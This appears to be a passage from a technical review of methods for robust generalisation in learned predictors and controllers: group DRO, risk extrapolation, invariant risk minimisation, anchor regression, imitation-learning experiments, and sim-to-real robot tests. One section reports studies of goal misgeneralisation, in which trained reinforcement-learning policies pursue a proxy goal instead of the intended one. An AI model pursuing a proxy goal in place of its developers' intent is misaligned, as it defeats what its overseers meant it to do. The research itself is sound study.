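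Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained neural networks with group DRO, choosing the groups from prior knowledge of likely misleading cues. When a network fitted its training data almost perfectly, group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group of test examples, because every group's training loss was near zero and the method could do little to lower one group's loss at the expense of another's. With strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits the training data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in three applications.

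Group DRO also needs a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes. Records in a plant log may not fit neatly into one group. For example, an hourly record that spans a change of crew belongs partly to both crews. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) criticises the assumption that each example belongs to exactly one group because this ignores uncertainty about the label.

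### Slightly negative weights

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend the set of mixtures by letting the weights fall slightly below zero. Their method minimises

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_e\lambda_eR_e\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\quad\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$. With risks of 0.2 and 0.6 and $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the worst value is $1.5\times0.6-0.5\times0.2=0.8$. A second predictor with a risk of 0.62 in both environments scores 0.62, so risk extrapolation prefers it even though it is less accurate in both. The reasoning is that a difference between the training environments may grow in use. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the method comes to require equal risks. A variant that penalises the variance of the risks was simpler and more stable in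 their experiments.

In the rack example, let the load and the sensor noise both have variance 1 in hall A and 4 in hall B. The training rules then give these predictors:

| Training rule | Weight on the sensor | Error in A | Error in B | Error at sensor noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| Risk extrapolation, $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$ | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 3.08 |
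| Equal risks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Group DRO optimises for hall B alone. Risk extrapolation optimises for a sensor noise variance of $1.5\times4-0.5\times1=5.5$, which neither hall has. A hall with that variance could exist, but in other problems a negative weight can give some events a negative probability.

Neither method covers a fault absent from every training environment. If no hall ever had a blocked fan, that event has probability zero in each environment, so any weighted sum of those probabilities is also zero, even if some weights are negative. Risk extrapolation can prepare a predictor for a known factor that moves outside its trained range, but it offers no guarantee for a factor that never appeared.

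Krueger and colleagues also prove that, in a linear system, a predictor whose risk stays equal under three different interventions on each feature must have the true causal coefficients. With twenty features, that would take 60 interventions. The proof assumes that the log records every cause, that no intervention acts on the outcome directly, and that the outcome is equally noisy everywhere. If the racks in hall B are noisier, equalizing the risks makes the predictor do worse in hall A than necessary. The method performed poorly in simulated systems with unequal noise.

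Krueger and colleagues added misleading features to the observations in two simulated control tasks, a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. Averaged over 10 runs, agents trained with risk extrapolation outperformed those trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or invariant risk minimisation. The researchers had tuned the settings on a third task, which makes the comparison more credible, but they also designed the misleading features.

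### ERM in a repeated game

Group DRO treats the future as a single choice by an adversary. Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper on online learning also analyses a repeated game in which the learner can retrain. In each round the learner commits to parameters $\hat\beta_t$, the adversary picks a mixture of the environments, and the learner pays its risk $f_t$ on that mixture. After $T$ rounds the regret is

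$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\hat\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta)$$

The second term is the total for the best single predictor, chosen in hindsight. In each round, ERM uses the parameters that minimise the total risk over all earlier rounds. Its regret grows no faster than $\log T$, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth against the worst adversary, so ERM is minimax-optimal in this sense. If the regret is $c\log T$ for some constant $c$, the average regret per round falls from $0.23c$ after 10 rounds to $0.007c$ after 1,000.

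The proof requires a convex set of parameters and a strongly convex loss, meaning that the loss curves upwards at no less than some fixed positive rate. The lower bound is informative only if no single predictor is optimal in every environment.

Negative weights make the game much harder. If the adversary can respond to each predictor, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret tends to zero. If the adversary must fix its choices in advance, ERM with added random noise achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate. But achieving regret that grows more slowly than $T$ is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

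These results support ERM for a predictor that engineers refit after every season. They are less informative about zero-shot transfer, where the controller runs on a new plant without retraining and one bad round may damage the plant. The results also assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Finally, the game holds each environment's data distribution fixed, whereas a controller's actions change what it observes later.

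### More environments than misleading features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how many environments invariant risk minimisation needs. Suppose the outcome $y$ is $+1$ if a rack will overheat within the hour and $-1$ otherwise. Some features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment. Another $d_e$ features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ depends on the environment. The learner observes a function of all the features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

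If that function is linear, the method recovers the best predictor based only on stable features when $E>d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. When $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses misleading features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the stable one, so the method will select it over the stable one.

Two misleading readings with noise variance 1 show how this happens. Suppose their means are $y(1,2)$ in hall A and $y(2,1)$ in hall B. Each reading is more informative in one hall than in the other, but their sum has mean $3y$ and the same variance in both. The sum therefore looks invariant, because its best weight is the same in both halls. In a new hall with means $-y(1,2)$, the sum has mean $-3y$, so that weight gives predictions with the wrong sign on average. Training on a third hall with means $y(1,1)$ would expose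 the problem, because the sum has mean $2y$ there. No other combination of the two readings looks invariant across all three halls. By the same count of one more environment than misleading dimensions, images with 1,000 misleading dimensions need at least 1,001 environments.

For non-linear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but isn't. In the space of misleading features, they draw a ball around each training environment that contains nearly all its records. The predictor uses only stable features inside these balls and every feature outside them, as ERM would. With 200 misleading dimensions, the share of training data outside the balls can be as small as $10^{-11}$, so the gradient penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, almost every record falls outside the balls. If the misleading features also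 reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

The theorem shows that the training objective allows such a predictor, but not that a network would learn it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise them. More overlap might prevent this failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, ERM or group DRO should do just as well.

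### Invariant predictors that generalise worse

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that does not depend on distant environments or many dimensions. The outcome and both features are each $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature has the wrong sign in 10 per cent of cases in every environment. The second has the wrong sign in 20 and 25 per cent of cases in the two training environments, and in 90 per cent in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

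| Predictor | Training, 20% wrong | Training, 25% wrong | Test, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| First feature only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear invariant risk minimisation | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear version, which underlies the gradient penalty, requires only that rescaling the prediction does not reduce the error in any environment. The two truly invariant predictors satisfy this condition, but so do others that use both features, and the method picks the one with the lowest training error. That predictor relies on the second feature more than ERM does. Adding training environments wouldn't change this choice as long as the second feature was wrong in less than 28 per cent of cases in each environment.

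The full, non-linear version can also select the worse predictor. In another example, two predictors are invariant. One has an error of 0.47 in every environment. The other does slightly better in training, so the method selects it, but its error approaches 0.50 in some new environments.

With limited data, measured frequencies never match exactly between environments, even when the true ones do. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in a three-environment example by at most half a percentage point, the exact linear constraint led to the predictor that always outputs zero. A finite penalty can tolerate such noise, but they know of no principled way to set its weight.

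### Weaker requirements

Some of these difficulties come from requiring exact invariance under changes of any size. Effect-invariance, described in the previous section, requires only that the advantage of one action over another stay the same.

Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, allow each environment its own linear coefficients but require the same set of causes and the same distribution of noise in the outcome everywhere. In the blocked-fan example, the coefficient of the load is 2 in hall A and 3 in hall B, but separate regressions leave a residual variance of 1 in both, so the load now passes the test. Mey and Castro prove that with enough data, any set that omits a true cause fails the test for almost all values of the coefficients. They suggest using the method to find out why a machine drifts as a component wears. A predictor for a third hall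 would still need some data from that hall, because knowing the causes doesn't supply the coefficients.

Anchor regression keeps a single set of coefficients but limits the size of the shifts. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an anchor $A$, a recorded variable such as the time period, location or batch. If $r=Y-X^\top b$ is the prediction error, the method minimises

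$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r\mid A]^2\big]$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors that predict consistently too high in one season and too low in another. For linear systems, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times their training size.

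In one of their examples, $X=A+H+N_X$ and $Y=X+2H+N_Y$, where $A$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and $H$ is unrecorded. In a plant, $A$ could be the season, $X$ the cooling-water temperature, $H$ the humidity and $Y$ the product temperature. The other terms have variance 1. If the seasonal shift in $X$ changes size, the mean squared errors are:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Shift 1, as in training | Shift 1.8 | Shift 5 |
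|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal predictor is the best of the three only for shifts above about 3.5. If future seasons resemble past ones with somewhat larger swings, using it would reduce accuracy to protect against larger shifts that may never occur at the plant.

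The anchor may also act directly on the outcome or on hidden variables, as *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) emphasises. The method can therefore tolerate some changes in the outcome's mechanism, but only shifts along directions that the training data contain. The theorem does not cover a fan fault that changes how strongly the load heats the rack, because that fault alters a coefficient.

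Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, require the predictor to handle only sufficiently likely environments. They assume that training and future environments are independent draws from one distribution, and minimise the level that the predictor's risk stays at or below in a share $\alpha$ of environments. With $\alpha=0.9$, the predictor may do badly in the worst tenth of environments. Setting $\alpha=1$ essentially restores the worst-case problem. They acknowledge that a tight guarantee requires many environments.

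The number of environments needed depends on how large a chance of a new worst result is acceptable. For a fixed predictor, the chance that its risk is higher in the next environment than in all $m$ earlier ones is $1/(m+1)$, ignoring ties. With four environments the chance is 20 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes 19. The chance is usually higher for a predictor trained on those same environments, because training lowers its risk there. The calculation also assumes that a new plant comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which is doubtful when the developer recorded only plants that were easy to instrument.

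### Inferring environments without labels

When a log has no environment labels, some methods try to infer them. A common approach is to train an ERM model first, then split the records into groups so that the model's errors differ as much as possible between them. If the model relied on a misleading cue, the split will separate cases where the cue worked from cases where it failed, and an invariance method can then reject the cue. But if the model relied mostly on a stable feature, the same procedure can make that feature look unreliable.

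No better way of dividing the data can solve the problem in general. Suppose a heating controller must infer whether anybody is home from a motion sensor and a carbon dioxide sensor, using equal amounts of data from two houses. In one case, the motion sensor is right 80 per cent of the time in both houses, while the carbon dioxide sensor is right 90 per cent of the time in the first and 70 per cent in the second. In the other case, the two sensors' accuracies are swapped. If the sensors err independently within each house, then in both cases each sensor is right in 80 per cent of the pooled records and both are right in 64 per cent. The pooled data have the same distribution in both cases, so it's impossible to tell from them which sensor is stable, even with unlimited records.

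Extra information, such as a house number or a date, can show which feature is stable if it tracks the change. The developer could also assume in advance that one kind of sensor is more reliable, but then the choice of stable feature would come from the assumption rather than the log.

### Plant logs and simulator draws

Plant logs usually include dates and equipment numbers, so developers can usually divide the data into training environments in several ways. Mey and Castro suggest using machines of the same model at different sites, different settings of one machine, or different time intervals. Each choice varies some factors and leaves others fixed.

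How much a set of training environments can rule out depends on the number of independent ways in which they differ. Seasons, for example, tend to change many readings together. Suppose the means of all the misleading readings in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model follow one annual cycle, $\mu_e=\mu_0+a_ev$, where only the number $a_e$ varies by month, and the noise stays the same. Any combination of readings with the same mean in January and July then has the same mean in every other month, so twelve monthly environments rule out no more combinations than January and July alone.

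Data from different units of equipment are more varied, but the units may also differ in the mechanism under study, as with the blocked fan. Different crews usually choose actions differently without changing the physics, which helps to separate an action's effect from the conditions that prompted it. This requires the crews to face similar conditions. If one crew always works at night, its habits and the cooler air change together. Rotating the crews across shifts would separate the two.

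Developers should not split a log into environments by outcome. An anchor must be a variable that nothing else in the system affects, and similar reasoning applies to environment labels. For example, labeling days by whether an overheating alarm went off fails this requirement because the rack temperature triggers the alarm.

A simulator avoids many of these problems. Each draw of its parameters is a labelled environment, and the developer can vary the parameters independently and make thousands of draws. Domain randomisation is ERM over these environments, and the robust control described earlier guards against the worst of them.

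But all the draws share the simulator's equations. If the equations omit a motor delay, as in the earlier one-variable plant, an invariance test will accept the immediate response to a command as a stable relation. Adding a log from the real machine as another environment could reveal the delay if the log recorded commands and responses at short enough intervals.

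## Controlled experiments on misleading cues and invariance methods

A researcher can tell why a policy fails by planting a misleading cue in the training environment and then changing the cue. These experiments show how readily policies learn to rely on such cues under ordinary training, and whether invariance methods remove that reliance.

### Copying the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two behaviour-cloned driving policies. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but the policy that sees the light fails on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on. This failure is called causal confusion, and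 it typically makes a policy do worse when it has more information.

A policy that repeats the previous action can score well on logged data. Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 time steps, for 20 steps at a time. The policy is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, so it matches the driver on about 99 per cent of the records, even though it would never brake on a journey that it started with the brake off.

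In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action, as a cue, to a policy's input in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The cue was either an extra number among the policy's measurements or a symbol drawn on the screen. A second policy, with the same architecture and demonstrations, received random noise in place of the number or saw the original screen without the symbol.

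Both policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policy without the cue approached the expert's return, while the policy with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the cue had lower prediction error on held-out records but scored lower when it played, so a developer choosing by accuracy on the log would have picked the worse policy.

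De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results from earlier work by Dequan Wang and colleagues that show a similar pattern without a planted cue. Two policies with the same architecture learned to drive in Grand Theft Auto V, but only one had access to the car's past positions. That policy predicted recorded actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it had more collisions (6.5 on average against 3.4) and a lower distance score (145 against 269). These results are consistent with causal confusion, but they don't isolate it as the planted cues do, because the collision counts varied widely (with spreads of 5.7 and 2.6) and past positions contain useful information as well as a trace of past actions.

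### Finding the cue by intervention

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the features. At each training step, the program draws a random mask $G$, a list of zeros and ones, replaces the features marked 0 with zeros, and gives the network the remaining features and the mask. With $n$ features, the trained network contains $2^n$ policies, one for each guess about which features the expert responded to.

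The second stage looks for the right mask, in one of two ways:

- In policy execution, the program runs the policy for one mask through a whole episode and records the total reward. It fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, draws the next mask with a preference for high predicted rewards, and repeats. In the car, masks that hide the brake light would lead to higher rewards, so the light would receive a negative weight.
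- With expert queries, the program collects states by running a mixture of the policies and selects those where the policies disagree most. The expert labels only these states, and the program scores each mask by how well its policy agrees with the labels.

Thirty features give about a billion masks, but the regression keeps the search manageable by fitting only one weight per feature and a constant.

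On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which matches whole runs to the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Expert queries also identified the true causes in both tasks but recovered less of the reward. DAgger, which has the expert label the states the learner visits, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

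The Atari games required an extra step because a single pixel isn't a meaningful feature. De Haan and colleagues first trained an encoder to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. Policy execution then matched the policy without the cue on Pong and UpNDown when both used the same encoder, and it improved the score on Enduro. Expert queries didn't work on these games. Separate features matter even in simple tasks. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar features with a random rotation, the reward after intervention fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

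Both versions need either trial runs or an available expert, which a fixed log can't supply. Trial runs with wrong masks are harmless in Pong but could be dangerous in a car. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) removed this requirement for one common case by assuming in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. The method can therefore train on recorded data alone, but it addresses only that cue.

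*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) later placed causal confusion in a general theory of hidden confounding. In the car example, it treats the hazard that makes the driver brake as the hidden factor, which affects both the braking and the light. The hazard resembles the wood stove in the heating example, but the stove left no trace in the log. A pedestrian may be plainly visible through the windscreen, so the driving log can contain the right cue and the cloned policy may still rely on the light.

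### Keeping the skill but missing the goal

Policies trained on rewards are also vulnerable to misleading cues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated training levels, but in the test it appeared at a random accessible place. The policies still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

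Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. They define it by comparing two explanations of a recorded run $\tau$. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the run averaged over policies that each seek some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over arbitrary rules that map observations to actions. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs,

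$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The researchers checked the definition on constructed runs in a small grid. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for runs that went efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for runs that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the games they judged the behaviour by inspection and further experiments.

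One of these experiments tested whether the policy had learned to "move right" or to "move to the end wall". The researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the character reached it, the character passed through and kept going. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates future reward and guides the policy. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. It had therefore learned a different cue from the policy, and anyone inspecting the critic alone would have wrongly predicted the policy's behavior.

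Success rates can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, because a character crossing the level often touches the coin on the way. When the trained agent missed the coin, it continued to the right. Its small advantage over the baseline may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

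Langosco and colleagues used a maze to test a cue based on appearance. They rewarded the policy for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Colour and shape had both identified the reward throughout training, so the policy could not have learned from the training data which one the developer meant.

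The cue needn't predict the reward perfectly. In another game, the policy had to collect keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policy made detours to collect the surplus keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed the reward.

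### How much variation removes the cue

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a fraction of the training levels. Doing so in 2 per cent of them, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger fractions reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level. Training didn't have to cover every test position, as long as it included enough levels in which running to the end missed the coin.

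Small variations were less effective in a maze where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the policy learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the policy kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner brings the mouse close to the cheese even when the cheese isn't exactly there, so the policy can still get much of the reward by going there.

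Both results agree with the theory of invariance on one point, that training must include cases where the cue and the reward separate. They also show that the amount of variation needed depends on how much following the cue reduces the reward, which the developer may not know beforehand. Someone must also suspect the cue in order to add the right variation. The 100,000 levels already differed greatly in layout, but this did not help while the coin stayed at the end.

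### Invariant policies in simulation

Invariance methods are supposed to find misleading cues without anyone naming them. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies the idea behind invariant risk minimisation to rewards. The learner looks for a representation on which a single policy is optimal in every training environment. In practice, each environment has its own policy, and the controller acts on the average of these policies. Training updates one policy at a time, holding the others fixed, to increase the reward that the average earns in that policy's environment.

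Their first test was a linear plant with 20 state variables. The policy observed the full state and 1,000 distracting readings, computed from the state by a random formula that differed in each environment. The table gives the average cost in a new environment; lower is better.

| Training method | 2 environments | 5 environments | 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled data | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
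| The same with a two-layer linear policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant policy optimisation | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Best policy with access to the state alone | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

The invariant method did best of the three that had to learn from the distracting readings, but the invariance condition can't be the whole explanation. Each action has 1,000 weights on the distracting readings, and ten environments impose at most 200 linear conditions on those weights, so many policies that use the readings are optimal in all ten. Which one a method finds depends on the details of training. The two-layer policy's results support this interpretation, because it doesn't compare environments and still lowered the cost considerably. With only 100 distracting readings and five environments, its cost was 36.3, lower than the 38.5 for the better of two versions of the invariant method.

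In the second test, a simulated robot had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was then tested with grey ones. The average reward was 0.85 for the invariant method and 0.80 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method trained on the pooled environments. The methods differed more in consistency. Over ten training runs, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the invariant method and 0.12 for PPO.

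The third test changed the dynamics rather than a cue. A robot arm with a hook learned to open doors whose hinge friction was 0 or 0.1, and the researchers tested it at friction from 1.1 to 1.5. The success rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent for the invariant method and from 97 to 78 per cent for PPO. The invariant method was ahead by 2 to 4 percentage points at each level, but the standard deviations over five training runs reached 13.7 points, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. The methods differed more clearly in behaviour. The invariant method learned to pull with the inside of the hook in all five runs, while in three runs PPO learned to use the outside, which works less reliably when friction is high.

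### Invariant imitation from fixed logs

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, address the case that de Haan and colleagues left open, in which the learner has only recorded demonstrations. They replace trial runs with logs from at least two environments, and their method needs no rewards. It extends the network of Zhang and colleagues, which separates a shared state from features specific to each environment, and the policy acts on the shared state alone. The training objective adds one term that keeps the shared state and the environment-specific features statistically independent, and another that discourages actions that a learned model predicts would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

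In three simulated control tasks, the researchers added copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test, they drew the multiplier at random between −1 and 1. For an Atari game, they rotated the screen by 10 degrees to the left or right in training and kept it upright in the test. Over ten runs per setting, with 1 to 20 demonstrations from each environment, policies trained with the invariant method consistently earned higher rewards than those trained with four imitation methods designed for a single environment. Adding the gradient penalty from invariant risk minimisation to those four methods generally didn't improve them and made training less stable.

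In the other test, the policy had to predict from hourly measurements in hospital records whether clinicians would put an intensive-care patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added a variable that matched the clinicians' decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.8 in the test environment. A policy that always predicted the opposite of this variable would be right in 85 per cent of the training records and 20 per cent of the test records.

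On the test records, the invariant method matched 85.5 per cent of the clinicians' decisions. Behaviour cloning matched 78.3 per cent, and the best of the other methods matched 79.4 per cent. All three figures are far above 20 per cent, so none of these methods relied on the planted variable alone. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained without that variable, so it's unclear how much of the variable's harmful effect the invariant method removed. Agreement with recorded decisions is also a poor guide to how a policy would perform if it made the decisions, as the Pong experiment showed.

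Bica and colleagues assume that the log contains everything that influenced the expert and that the environments differ only in irrelevant features. The planted variables satisfy the second assumption by construction, but logs from two real hospitals or plants might not, since staff and equipment usually differ too.

### A competition on control from logs

Researchers who propose a method usually also design its tests. A 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference separated these roles. *Learning by Doing* (Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's two tracks, which invited entrants from causal inference, control engineering and reinforcement learning to control simulated systems from logged data alone.

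The chemical track had 12 reaction systems, each with 15 substances and eight controls. Entrants received 20 recorded runs of each system and had to choose one initial impulse for each of 50 new starting conditions, so that the concentration of a target substance would end up near a given value. The organisers had built confounding into the logged controls, so a control could appear to have an effect that it didn't have. The score combined the distance from the target value with a penalty for large controls, and lower scores were better.

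| Entry | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | True equations | 0.087 |
| First place | Estimated the network of reactions, then its equations | 0.089 |
| Second place | Neural network that predicts the target | 0.339 |
| Third place | Neural network that predicts the target | 0.339 |
| No control | – | 0.969 |

The robot track had 24 simulated arms. Entrants sent abstract commands that an unknown matrix converted into motor voltages, sometimes with more commands than motors. The log held 50 runs per arm, in which the arm moved between random positions. In the test, the arm had to follow different kinds of path. The winner of this track also inferred a model of the system, then derived the control from it. According to Weichwald and colleagues, the winning solutions outperformed direct estimation of a control's effect by a significant margin in both tracks.

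Whether this counts as a win for causal methods depends on what "causal methods" means. The winning chemical entry estimated which substances affect which others, and this is a causal model because it predicts the effects of interventions. But control engineers have long done the same and called it system identification, and the method did not search for relations that stay invariant across environments. The entrants also had unusual help, since they knew the general form of the chemical equations and that the 12 systems shared one structure.

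Weichwald and colleagues suggest that assuming a model structure acts as strong regularisation and makes control robust to changes in the environment. The competition supports this for starting conditions and paths that the logs didn't cover. It didn't test changes in the dynamics, because entrants had logs from every system used in the tests.

### Choosing a model without test data

Researchers can compare invariance methods more broadly in image classification, where many data sets are divided into environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven such data sets. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. For each method and test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of a penalty,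 and repeated the whole study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

Choosing among those 20 combinations by validation error in the training conditions can defeat the purpose of the method. In the server rack example, the pooled predictor, which uses the downstream sensor, has a lower average error than the invariant one on new records from the two training halls (0.71 against 1), so validation there would select the pooled predictor. Training in one hall and validating in the other doesn't solve the problem, because a predictor that uses the sensor still has a slightly lower average error (0.97 against 1). Only records from a hall with a much noisier sensor would reveal the pooled predictor's weakness.

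Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these three ways of choosing. One of their data sets, Colored MNIST, contains coloured handwritten digits. The relation between colour and label changes between environments, so colour acts much like a planted cue. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environments.

| Validation records from | ERM, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven sets | Best method, all seven sets |
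|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| The test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average, whichever selection rule was used. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four standard data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They note that the specialised methods might gain from the same changes, so the result doesn't refute the earlier work. However, an advantage over a weakly tuned baseline is poor evidence for a method, and tuning alone could account for differences as small as those in the door-opening test.

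Colored MNIST is an important exception to the average result over seven data sets. In the other six, the environments differ in image style, such as photographs and cartoons, and the relation between image and label probably stays the same, so invariance methods have little to correct. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation was 11.7 points more accurate than ERM when validation used the test environment, but it had no advantage when validation used the training environments. The search had produced a better network, but nobody could have identified it from the training environments.

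DomainBed dates from 2020 and mostly used ResNet-50, a moderately sized image network, so its ranking may not hold for later, much larger networks. It also involves no feedback, but the problem of choosing settings applies equally to controllers. Sonar and colleagues, Bica and colleagues, and the competition all used a simulation or a set of records as the new environment, where running a trial takes very little effort. Sonar and colleagues propose treating a simulator and the real robot as two training environments, but they had not yet tried this. Validating 20 candidate policies on a real plant would require 20 trials on the machine, and the transfer would no longer be strictly zero-shot, because the developer would have used results from the new environment to choose the policy.

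## Simulation-trained robots tested on hardware

Hardware trials expose a policy to factors that nobody modelled, but they are slow and parts break, so many of the best-known results are based on about ten trials per policy.

### A hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand moved by tendons. Whenever the block reaches its target orientation, the policy receives a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, takes more than 80 seconds to reach a target, or completes 50 rotations.

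All training took place in simulation, with domain randomisation of the physical parameters. The team centred many of the ranges on calibrated values:

| Parameter | Variation |
|---|---|
| Object dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| Masses of the object and the hand's links | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Motor gain | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
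| Joint limits and gravity | Normally distributed noise added |

The team also imitated effects missing from the simulator, including play in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, tracking markers that briefly freeze, and small random forces on the block. They withheld the hand's touch readings from the policy because those readings also depend on air pressure and temperature and would be hard to simulate. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips instead.

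To find out which additions mattered, they trained five policies and ran each ten times on the real hand:

| Training simulator | Median rotations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| No imitation of missing effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 and 6 |

The researchers interleaved the trials, so wear on the hand would have affected all five policies alike. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the variations helped, despite the small number of trials. The full policy still did much worse on hardware than in simulation, where its median was 50.

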